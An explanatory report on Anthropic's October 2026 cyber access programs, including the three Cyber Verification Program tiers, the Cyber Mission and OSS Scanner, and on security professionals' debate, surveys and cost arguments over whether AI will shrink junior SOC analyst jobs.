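# Security professionals' debate over Anthropic's October 2026 cyber programs and defenders' jobs

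## What Anthropic announced in October 2026

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, made two announcements in October 2026 aimed at people who defend computer systems against attack. On 6 October it expanded the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer blocks on security work. On 8 October it launched the Cyber Mission, a longer-term effort to support the defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

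The news site Cybernews reported that security professionals on Reddit and similar forums were divided over the announcement. Some feared for junior jobs or disliked relying on a large AI provider, while others welcomed the automation of routine work. Whether either group is right depends in part on which tasks the programs cover, who can use them and what they cost.

### What defenders do

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its software collects records from laptops, servers, email and network equipment, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack, such as when one employee logs in from two countries within an hour. Many alerts are harmless, so someone has to sort the real and urgent ones from the rest, which is called triage.

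Larger SOCs often divide their analysts into levels. Level 1 analysts work through the alert queue, close the false alarms and pass on whatever looks serious. Level 2 analysts investigate those cases and work out which machines and accounts an attacker has reached. Level 3 analysts look for intruders that no alert has caught, and many also write the rules that produce the alerts, a task known as detection engineering. In a small company, one person may do all of this.

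After the team confirms an attack, an incident responder cuts off the attacker, finds out what the attacker took or changed, and helps get systems running again. Part of that work is malware analysis, which means taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does.

Other defenders look for weaknesses before an attacker does. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Vulnerability analysts run scanning tools, check which reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first, work that is also called triage. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. A red team does something similar over a longer period, imitating a particular kind of adversary to see whether the defenders notice.

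Beginners usually start with first-line alert triage in a SOC, or in a job that is mostly routine scanning and report writing. Penetration testing and incident response also have junior jobs, but employers more often want some years of experience for them.

### From Project Glasswing to the October expansion

The October announcements go back to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software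 FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since patched both.

An attacker could use the same skill, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers got models of similar ability. CyberScoop reported that in June the company added about 150 organizations in 15 countries to an initial group of roughly 50.

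Most security professionals work for none of these organizations, and Anthropic's public models were becoming harder for them to use because the company had begun adding cyber safeguards, automatic checks (classifiers) that block or redirect requests that look like hacking. A penetration tester's request often looks exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic had already promised in April a Cyber Verification Program (CVP) for professionals whose legitimate work ran into the blocks. The first version reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, two of the company's general-purpose model lines, but did not include Mythos. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it also said it intended to expand the CVP and offer Mythos-class abilities to many more organizations for specific defensive tasks.

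Anthropic took an intermediate step on 21 August, when it made Mythos 5, the successor to the Preview, available through Claude Security. This tool scans a business customer's own code and returns a list of findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt a model directly and steer it toward harm, and that a user who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, has far less room for misuse. The company was also working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

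By late September the restricted models no longer had a clear lead over the public ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, but safeguards keep ordinary customers from using its full hacking ability. Anthropic had deliberately made these safeguards broad for the time being while it worked on reducing false alarms. The October expansion therefore mainly changes for whom Anthropic removes the safeguards, and to what extent.

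### Three tiers of access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the old CVP's single tier with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include the same models, which at launch were Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic planned to add later models and has since added Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in what the safeguards allow. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

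| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers |
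| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | Penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for review | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None |

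All tiers prohibit some activities, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage.

Red Team Access has much stricter entry requirements than Defense Access. For Defense Access, an individual such as a bug bounty hunter, who reports flaws to companies for a reward, verifies their identity with a government photo ID and describes their security work. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number and confirms that it has some basic security controls. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof of standing in its own name, such as a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability or a recognized testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof can apply with a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers who hold offensive security certifications,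 public information about its testing services, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past year. In-house red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Specialized Access is narrower still. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and running a power grid or a water utility is not enough to qualify. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new application, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. Participants in all tiers accept conditions on monitoring and withdrawal of access, which add to the worry about depending on one provider.

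Approval covers work on an organization's own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs a second approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic first opened applications only for managed services. It now also accepts products built on Defense Access, if customers cannot direct the model themselves.

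Of the jobs described above, Defense Access matches the work of incident responders, malware analysts and vulnerability analysts, and Red Team Access matches that of penetration testers. The tiers are less relevant to level 1 SOC analysts. Anthropic tells customers that they do not need the CVP to triage security alerts, review code or patch known issues, because the generally available models already do these things. The blocks that Anthropic lifted in October therefore mostly did not cover alert triage, the task on which many beginners start. If AI is displacing first-line analysts, the more likely cause is models and products that employers could already buy before the expansion. The CVP matters more directly to people who validate exploits or carry out authorized attacks, work that tends to come later in a career.

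### How much each tier unblocks

Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular. Older benchmarks test models on isolated exercises, and leading models have come close to solving them all. CyScenarioBench uses scenarios meant to resemble real cyber campaigns, with uncertainty and steps that depend on one another.

The test of Claude Opus 5.5 comprised 50 tasks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), it came out as follows:

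- Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46.
- With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. It completes the same number with no safeguards at all.

CyScenarioBench tests offensive ability, most of which Anthropic designed Defense Access to withhold. The 46 blocked tasks are evidence that passing the tier's lighter identity check does not give someone a capable attack tool. The benchmark has little bearing on how smoothly the tier works for an incident responder or a malware analyst. Anthropic does warn approved users that the safeguards may still block some permitted work.

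Under Red Team Access, the safeguards no longer lower an approved tester's results on this benchmark, so the 16 tasks that Opus 5.5 failed reflect the model's own limits. Completing 34 of 50 realistic attack scenarios, or 68 percent, is a strong result for software that any approved team can run many times. It does not mean the model can do 68 percent of a penetration tester's job, which also includes agreeing with the client on what to attack, avoiding damage to live systems and explaining the findings.

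### Counting the flaws

Along with the new tiers, Anthropic published a count of the vulnerabilities its models had found. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code between April and October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter of the total, have so far been rated high or critical in severity.

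The larger number, 129,000, comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic therefore considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the survey figure or Anthropic's projection against a public list, because companies do not normally publish every flaw they find in their own code.

A small part of the record is public. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, collected 300 vulnerabilities whose public entries credit Anthropic or Project Glasswing. The Hacker News reported that 39 of them were critical and 141 high in severity, and that attackers had exploited two of the 300. One was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other was in a file-sharing server called Rejetto HFS. The Hacker News took this as a sign that not every flaw an AI system finds is exploitable or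 would do much harm. That is a fair reading, but exploitation would also be rare if maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of the project. The 300 flaws are also about 0.2 percent of the total that Anthropic reports, and they may not resemble the rest.

The totals also don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Two days later, when it introduced the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It said that finding flaws had become easy but verifying and fixing them was still slow, and that the defenders of infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources for that work.

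### The Cyber Mission

The first part of the Cyber Mission, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, covers operational technology, meaning the controllers, control software and industrial networks that run physical plants. This equipment stays in service for decades, and operators often cannot switch it off to install a patch. Known flaws can therefore stay open for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Finding more flaws with AI does not by itself shorten that time.

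Anthropic works here through companies that operators already rely on. The eleven founding partners are:

- the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC
- the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks
- the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

They receive Anthropic's most advanced models, on-site engineers, and threat research to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. Several were already using Claude for this work. Hitachi will also join the program's working groups and contribute its knowledge of industrial equipment.

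Anthropic described the program as a first step with a small group, meant to establish which methods are practical, and acknowledged that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Testing is one difficulty, and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that it was unclear how the participating companies would try out and install fixes without disrupting the utilities. The announced plan does at least leave the work with established security firms and their staff. Anthropic supplies those firms and does not take over the defense of a power grid itself.

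A related program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments has been running since June. Anthropic says it has since given models and technical support to more than half of the states.

The second part of the Cyber Mission is OSS Scanner, which uses Anthropic's strongest models to periodically scan open-source projects that sign up. Each report describes a vulnerability, demonstrates how an attacker could exploit it and suggests a patch. The service grew out of Anthropic's earlier work with the maintainers of large projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that some of these maintainers asked for everything the model had found in their software, including unreviewed findings.

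No one at Anthropic checks these reports before they go out, which makes them faster but means some will be wrong. Constantin adds that Anthropic caps its liability for the service at $1,000. A maintainer who signs up gets an automated search for flaws but has to triage the reports it produces. The demonstration attached to each report should help, but someone still has to run it to see whether the attack works, and to judge whether the proposed patch breaks anything else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most of the triage and patching as well.

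### What is free and what is not

The phrase "free AI tools", used in the forum debate, fits OSS Scanner, which is free for open-source projects, but not the CVP, which is aimed at Anthropic's customers. The table lists the price terms of each offer, including older ones easily confused with the October announcements.

| Offer | For whom | Price terms |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that sign up | Free |
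| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security professionals and organizations | Requires a paid plan, an account with billing set up, or access through a cloud provider or other platform |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Founding partners, for work on their customers' systems | Not announced |
| Project Glasswing, on the April terms | Selected organizations | Up to $100 million in usage credits, then a charge for use of Mythos Preview |
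| Claude Security with Mythos 5 | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Normal usage charges, no separate add-on |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Organizations that help to secure open-source software | $35 million in credits, which Anthropic awards as grants |

CVP approval changes which blocks apply to a customer's account, but the customer still pays for the account and for using the models. Anthropic does not offer the program on its Free plan, so a person must buy a plan or credits, or link a cloud account, before applying. On the Pro plan for individuals, Mythos models are available only through additional usage credits. The larger Max and Ultra plans include them, but customers can use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. Fable is a publicly available line with stricter cyber safeguards. A volunteer maintainer can have a project scanned for free,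 but needs a paid account to ask Mythos about the results under the CVP.

Heavy use can be expensive. Under the April terms, Project Glasswing participants who had used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. These prices were set for the Preview and may not apply to the models in the CVP, but they show that Anthropic planned from the start to charge for this kind of work once the introductory credits ran out.

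Sabin reported that Anthropic did not specify whether partners in the infrastructure program would get the models free of charge, or who would cover the computing costs. The announcement promises models, engineers and research, but no published term confirms that these are donations. Johnson wrote more broadly that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had started programs that supply their technology to businesses and governments "free of charge" for defense. That description fits the credits that Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners, but it is wrong for the CVP, so an employer comparing that program with a junior analyst's salary has to count the cost of both.

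## What security professionals said about it

Cybernews reported that some forum commenters feared for junior jobs, some disliked relying on a large provider, and some were relieved at losing routine work. It said most agreed that human judgment remains essential.

One person can hold all four views, so a divided forum doesn't necessarily contain two opposed groups. A level 1 analyst on a night shift may be glad that software now closes the false alarms but suspect that the employer won't replace the next colleague who leaves. The same analyst may insist that a person should decide whether to disconnect a hospital's server, and dislike that an outside company sets the price of the software that recommends disconnecting it.

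Analysts who commented can tell from their own shifts whether a tool has saved them work. They are less able to predict whether the industry will hire fewer beginners next year, because someone working in one SOC sees hiring at only one employer.

### What forum comments can show

Forum comments are good evidence of the arguments people in a field are making and the reasons they give for them. A working analyst may also mention a detail that no survey would have asked about, such as a type of alert that a new tool keeps closing by mistake.

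Comments are poor evidence of how many people hold a view, because people who are angry or worried have more reason to write them than others do. Most Reddit users also write under pseudonyms, so readers usually cannot tell whether a prediction about the end of junior hiring comes from a hiring manager, a student who has never worked in a security operations center or a vendor's marketing department.

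Votes on Reddit don't reliably show how many security professionals agree with a comment, because users may vote for it for being funny or blunt. The site also tends to put popular comments near the top, where more people see them and vote on them. A flat statement that SOC jobs are finished will often do better than a careful paragraph about which tasks a model handles badly. A journalist who writes about the thread then picks a few comments and has good reason to choose clear ones that contradict each other, which can make the discussion look more evenly split than it was.

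For these reasons, "most agreed" is an impression, not a measurement. Measuring agreement would require defining a group, asking all its members or a random sample the same question, and counting the answers. A comment thread leaves out readers who don't comment, and commenters who write about prices may never mention human judgment. The claim that human judgment remains essential is also so broad that people can accept it while disagreeing about what will happen to jobs. If a company replaced eight level 1 analysts with a model and two experienced reviewers, the reviewers, the eight analysts and the manager who let them go could all agree with the claim.

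A small thread on the certification body CompTIA's forum for instructors shows both the use and the weakness of such evidence. On 23 April, Dr. Carlton (2026) posted a link to an article about Claude Mythos by the consultancy Bain, and another member asked for Carlton's opinion of it. On 11 June, a third member passed on a rumor from Ireland that companies there were not renewing level 1 SOC contracts, and asked how to prepare students for this.

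The rumor is second-hand, with no employer, number or cause given. The contracts may have lapsed because AI took over the triage, because the work moved to a cheaper country, or because a client cut its budget. The rumor may still be an early sign of a real trend, and a teacher is right to take an interest. Job postings and payroll records could confirm it or rule it out, but more comments could not.

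### The Swimlane survey

Swimlane, which sells automation software to SOCs, published a survey called *The New SOC Career Ladder* on 30 September, six days before Anthropic expanded the CVP. Swimlane questioned 500 security workers in the United States and the United Kingdom between August and September, according to Kitson (2026), in *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*. All of them worked at organizations that already used AI. The survey came too early to measure the reaction to Anthropic's programs, but it covered entry-level jobs, job satisfaction and skills.

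On the future of the SOC career path, Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, gives these results:

| What respondents expected | Share |
|---|---|
| New specialized roles in AI oversight, validation and orchestration | 41% |
| Higher requirements for entry-level roles | 37% |
| Fewer opportunities for junior analysts to gain experience | 10% |
| A career path that stays largely the same | 1% |

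The survey's best-known figure, that 47 percent expect a steeper path into the profession, combines the 37 percent and the 10 percent. Respondents apparently could give only one answer. If so, 47 percent may be too low, because someone who chose "new specialized roles" could also believe that beginners will struggle to get in. A job checking an AI system's conclusions is easier to give to someone who has investigated attacks before.

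*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that far fewer respondents, only a small share, expected traditional roles simply to shrink. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) goes further than these answers do, saying in its summary line that AI is "likely to eliminate some entry-level SOC roles". An employer can raise the requirements for a junior post and still fill it, but a post that now requires two years of experience is effectively closed to an applicant with none.

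The sample included security leaders, some of whom presumably set the requirements for junior jobs. When they say that requirements will rise, they are partly predicting their own behavior, so their answer is more informative than an outsider's guess. It is still an expectation, and Swimlane did not count vacancies or hires.

Among respondents, 88 percent said that AI had improved their job satisfaction. While 62 percent said AI was helping them develop their skills, 24 percent said it was limiting them. Improved satisfaction was about equally common in both groups, reported by 92 percent of those who said AI helped and 91 percent of those who said it limited them. The groups had about 310 and 120 people, so the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

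Zorz concludes that a contented analyst may be turning into a senior investigator or may just be enjoying a lighter workload, and that a manager has to ask about skills separately to find out. About 14 percent of respondents reported neither effect on their skills. Since 88 percent of all respondents were more satisfied, only around two-thirds of this group can have been. This suggests that people like their jobs better where AI has noticeably changed the work, whether or not they are learning from it.

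Forty-three percent of respondents said they spent less time on repetitive tasks and more on broader responsibilities. Just over a third said they had more time to investigate complex threats, and the same share said they could do more strategic work or work with other departments. More than four in ten spent less time investigating threat patterns they already knew. About a third said AI had saved them time reviewing and triaging alerts. That is a modest share, given that all their organizations have adopted AI, and it is little evidence that software has taken over the alert queue at most of them. The share may be low partly because respondents included leaders and senior analysts, who do little triage.

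Leaders gave a more positive account than practitioners. According to Kitson, 74 percent of leaders described their organization's use of AI in security as extensive, compared with 49 percent of practitioners. Fifty-two percent of leaders said they could handle more security activities, compared with 36 percent of practitioners. Swimlane itself noted that the leaders and practitioners came from different organizations, so the gap does not prove that managers misjudge their own teams. The gap does suggest that results depend on who responds. If practitioners and job seekers write most of the comments on security forums, those comments would be gloomier than what is said at a management conference, even if everyone reported honestly.

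How an employer introduces AI may also matter. About four in ten respondents said their organization had formally rewritten analysts' roles around higher-value work, and a similar share said duties had changed informally. Of the first group, 71 percent said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction. Companies that rewrite roles may also be better employers in other ways, so the redesign may not be the cause. Respondents at firms with 10,000 or more employees were half as likely as those at midsize firms to report a large improvement.

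The survey included only people with jobs, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. It left out analysts whose employers had dismissed the whole first line, and graduates who had applied for fifty posts without an interview. In a random sample of 500, chance could shift the 47 percent figure by about four points in either direction, but selection bias could shift it further.

Another reason for caution is that Swimlane profits when SOCs automate, and a finding that nearly nine in ten users are happier with AI helps it sell its product. The figures on skills and entry-level jobs are less convenient for the company. Its chief executive, Cody Cornell, told Muncaster's publication, Infosecurity Magazine, that routine work has been one way analysts learn the fundamentals. This admission carries more weight from a seller of automation than it would from a critic. However, Swimlane's advice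 that employers should make the oversight of AI a formal responsibility also suits a company whose product needs oversight.

An earlier vendor survey fits the more optimistic reading. Muncaster recalls that Abnormal AI, which sells email security, reported in 2025 that 44 percent of SOCs planned to move their level 1 analysts up to level 2 or 3. In the same survey, 73 percent of analysts complained that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. This does not contradict Cornell, because analysts learn what a normal message looks like from the first few dozen phishing emails and learn little from the next thousand. SOCs that promote their current level 1 analysts also may not hire anyone to replace them.

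### Where the survey and the forums agree

The survey supports the forum commenters who welcome the end of routine work, at least for people who still have a job. The working professionals surveyed were overwhelmingly pleased with AI, but nearly half expected it to become harder to enter the profession, so that worry is not confined to people who dislike the technology or have failed to find work.

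The survey offers some support, though not a majority, for the agreement on human judgment that Cybernews described. In Muncaster's account, 48 percent would rely on their own judgment if an AI recommendation conflicted with the available evidence or could disrupt business operations. The question covered only those situations, and the other 52 percent did not necessarily prefer the AI's judgment. Nearly all respondents, 92 percent, were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation, but a poll cannot establish whether they could. Their most common main worry about expanding AI, named by roughly one in five, was that analysts would rely too heavily on its recommendations. The risk of exposing sensitive data came just behind.

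Security writers made similar points under their own names in November. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, argued that overreliance on AI could erode the creativity, clear communication and critical thinking that a team needs when it has no playbook to follow. Two days later Kjoelen (2026), in *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, urged managers to balance automation with hands-on training. Readers can look up both writers' experience and employers, but two opinions do not provide a count to support "most agreed".

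The survey has little on dependence on a large provider, and no figure to compare with the forum comments about it. Relying on an AI system's recommendations is a habit of the analyst, and would be just as risky if the company ran the model on its own computers. Dependence on a supplier involves prices, rules and outages, which analysts can't control. The worry about sensitive data is more relevant, since a team that uses an outside model may have to send it records from its own network.

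### The same argument in February and April

Security professionals had already argued about Anthropic's products twice that year. On 20 February 2026, the company released a limited research preview of Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Soffer (2026) reported that shares in security companies immediately fell sharply and fears about jobs spread online.

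The fall in share prices is weak evidence about jobs. Investors were judging whether customers would keep paying the existing security companies. If a business replaces another company's scanner with Anthropic's, the seller of the old scanner loses money, but the business still needs someone to deal with the findings. Soffer considered the work of experienced researchers, rather than junior staff, most exposed. Soffer wrote that finding hidden flaws had until then depended on these researchers combing through thousands of lines of code, and that in many cases this was no longer the most efficient method.

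The reaction to Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing in April was about attackers and repairs at least as much as careers. IT Brew (2026) found guarded optimism among some security professionals. ITPro's *AI is raising the stakes for cyber professionals* treated the restricted release of Mythos as a bad sign for security teams, because it showed that a leading developer was seriously concerned about misuse, and OpenAI was reportedly considering a similar step. More capable attackers would give defenders more to do, which is a reason to doubt that they will lose work, but a busier team may buy software instead of hiring.

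David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, doubted that Mythos would change much. Lindner told Fortune (2026) that finding vulnerabilities had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix." Lindner cited Anthropic's statement that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and added that the model did little against social engineering, in which an attacker poses as an employee's boss or IT staff to get into a system.

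Contrast sells software security tools, so Lindner was judging a possible competitor. The 99 percent figure is also less damning than it sounds, because Anthropic published it with the announcement, before most maintainers had time to write a patch. But the main point held up, as Anthropic acknowledged six months later that verification and repair were the slow part. A model that finds more flaws can therefore add to the work of the people who have to fix them.

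In a thread on the forum of OpenWrt, a free, open-source operating system for routers, one participant wrote that the Glasswing announcement had frightened highly technical senior managers, and asked whether the project would try to get Anthropic's security scanning. Participants discussed why it should, and noted that Anthropic's page for open-source projects did not mention security scanning. The argument for asking was that such tools could let unskilled people exploit flaws that several audits had missed. The thread did not discuss jobs, which were unlikely to be the main concern for a project that depends on volunteers.

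By May, a Duke University advice page, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI and the Future of Cybersecurity Careers* (2026), was telling students that AI would change security jobs significantly without eliminating them. It listed vulnerability triage, reproducing exploits and log review among the tasks that would be automated, and predicted more demand for people who can direct AI security systems, validate their findings and manage their governance. Swimlane's respondents expected something similar four months later. Both forecasts imply a difficulty for students, because beginners can do triage and log review in a first job, while validating a model's findings usually takes someone who has already done triage.

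### What was new in October

Most security professionals who commented on Glasswing in April were probably not taking part in it. After 6 October many could apply for access themselves, which made complaints about a large provider more concrete. Commenters could now compare the application, the conditions and the price with the work saved.

The launch of OSS Scanner two days later answered the question on the OpenWrt forum for open-source projects. Volunteer maintainers who have to check the reports may get more routine work before they get any relief.

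Anthropic presented the Cyber Mission as support for people with decades of security experience. That description fits a senior engineer at a water utility or the longtime maintainer of a software library. It does not address a beginner's worry about getting a first job, though much of the forum debate was about beginners.

On 26 October Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, complained that the debate over AI in security lacked nuance and had split into unproductive "camps" in the previous few weeks. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) accepted that AI might become able to rewrite much of today's software within 18 months, but did not believe that anyone could deploy the rewritten software in that time. Ellis also expected AI to make security work faster and more urgent without changing its fundamentals.

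The difference between what a model can do and what organizations can put into practice also matters for jobs. A model that clears an alert queue in a test affects hiring only after an employer has connected it to the company's systems and decided which alerts it may close without human approval. Every organization in Swimlane's sample already used AI, but about half of the practitioners did not yet consider its use extensive.

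## The fear that junior security jobs will disappear

The fear for junior jobs depends on what employers do as much as on what AI models can do. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Employers hire beginners mainly for routine work, such as sorting alerts, running scans and writing reports.
2. AI can now do much of that work.
3. AI costs less than a junior salary.
4. Employers will take the saving by employing fewer people, and will not spend it on better security.

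The fear is that entry-level hiring will fall. This could happen without layoffs if employers don't replace level 1 analysts who leave or are promoted. Applicants would lose out, and layoff counts don't include them.

### Can AI do a beginner's work?

The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training and certifications, supports the first premise. It says junior staff have traditionally learned by doing repetitive analysis.

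Employers also hire beginners because they will need investigators in a few years. A company may take on five juniors in the hope of keeping two as level 2 analysts, and alert-sorting software cannot supply those future analysts. This may not protect beginners for long, since a trained analyst can leave for a competitor. Most companies would rather hire someone another company has trained, and they have even less reason to train their own people once software handles the alert queue.

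Arctic Wolf, which monitors its customers' networks for attacks, provides some of the best evidence that AI can do the work. According to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026), the company claims that AI agents now resolve 60 percent of its customers' security investigations without human intervention. People and AI together handle another 38 percent, up from 1 percent a year earlier, and people alone handle 2 percent.

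Arctic Wolf profits from this claim. The figure counts closed investigations, so a real break-in that an agent wrongly dismisses counts as resolved until someone discovers the mistake. The figure also measures cases rather than hours. Suppose 60 of 100 investigations are easy and would take an analyst five minutes each, while the other 40 would take 45 minutes each. Automating the easy ones would save five hours out of 35. Savings on the harder cases depend on how much of the work the AI does, which the percentages do not show.

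Omar Santos, a distinguished engineer at Cisco, still considers first-line SOC analysis one of the roles that AI is changing fastest. In Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), he writes that agents are now generally effective at sorting alerts, looking up threat information and following standard decision trees. Cisco sells security products too, but his description matches the daily work of level 1 analysts.

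However, workers use AI for fewer tasks than it could help with. An Anthropic comparison in March 2026 found that a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while people were using Claude at work for 33 percent. Legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can all slow adoption. The gap has probably narrowed since, as models have improved and more companies have connected them to their systems. Even so, only about a third of the workers in Swimlane's September survey said that AI had saved them time on alerts.

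The first two premises are therefore true of much of a level 1 analyst's job, although employers have been slow to act on them. They are less true of a junior job at a small company, where the employee may spend half the day persuading colleagues to install updates.

### What a junior analyst costs

Whether AI is cheaper than a junior analyst depends on the model. If investigating an alert takes 50,000 tokens of input, mostly log records, and 5,000 tokens of output, it would cost just under $1.90 at the April prices for Claude Mythos Preview. A hundred alerts a day would cost about $68,000 a year, which is not much less than one junior salary.

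Alert triage rarely needs the most expensive model, though. A model at a tenth of the price would do the same work for less than $7,000 a year. Cisco recommends small models for routine triage and the strongest ones for difficult cases. An employer that staffs the queue day and night also needs at least four people on 40-hour weeks for each position, not counting holiday cover.

Besides tokens, the employer has to pay for people to connect the model to the company's systems, check its conclusions and deal with its mistakes. Cisco warns that a cheap model can end up costing more than an expensive one if it is wrong twice as often. One missed intrusion could wipe out years of savings. These costs are a bigger burden for a company with a few dozen alerts a day than for a provider that watches hundreds of networks, because the provider can spread the setup work over all its customers. Large SOCs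 and managed security providers have the most to save, and they also employ many first-line analysts.

### What employers do with the saving

The main reason to doubt that employers will cut security teams is that these teams are often short of people. The 2025 workforce study by ISC2, a membership association that certifies security professionals, found that 63 percent of organizations had a slight or significant shortage of security staff (Monsanto, 2025, *Headcount grew in 2025, but skills shortages remain an issue*). A team with a long list of unpatched systems could spend the time that AI saves on patching them.

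Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more general version of this point in the spring. He argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can expand to fill a person's whole day and make that person about ten times as productive. But according to Fortune (2026), he warned a month later that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

A shortage doesn't guarantee that an employer will pay for more staff. ISC2's respondents described what their teams lacked, which can be much more than their budgets allow. In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three areas for investment over the next two years. AI-powered defense was the most common choice, at 36 percent, while 25 percent chose investment in people. An understaffed team with no money for another analyst may well buy software, and the managers who approve the purchase may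 then see no need for the analyst.

Even an employer that spends all its savings on better security may not hire beginners, because the extra work may require experience. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave this reason for the company's own preference for experienced people. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A senior researcher who once needed a large team to run experiments can now give that work to Claude.

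The employer could instead pair an inexpensive beginner with a capable model and save on senior salaries. But Ian Molloy, who heads security research at IBM, cautions in Cisco's report that people without expertise in a field may be more willing to trust an AI agent and keep approving its recommendations. That is a serious risk in a job where approving a bad recommendation can shut down a hospital's network.

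The fourth premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Entry-level hiring can fall even while the total number of security jobs stays level or rises, if employers fill new posts mainly with experienced people. Applicants without experience may then find it almost as hard to get a job as they would if the profession were shrinking.

### Employers report cuts at several levels

The security vendor Barracuda surveyed 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries about AI and their teams for its *Cybersecurity Skills Gap Report*. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*, reports that 56 percent had seen reductions in their professional workforce linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher-level roles.

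An even split can still leave one group at greater risk. If a team of four juniors and twelve senior people cuts one of each, it loses a quarter of its juniors but only a twelfth of its senior people. On a team made up mostly of juniors, the senior people would lose the larger share. The report's result is evidence against the idea that AI threatens only beginners, but it can't show which group is more exposed.

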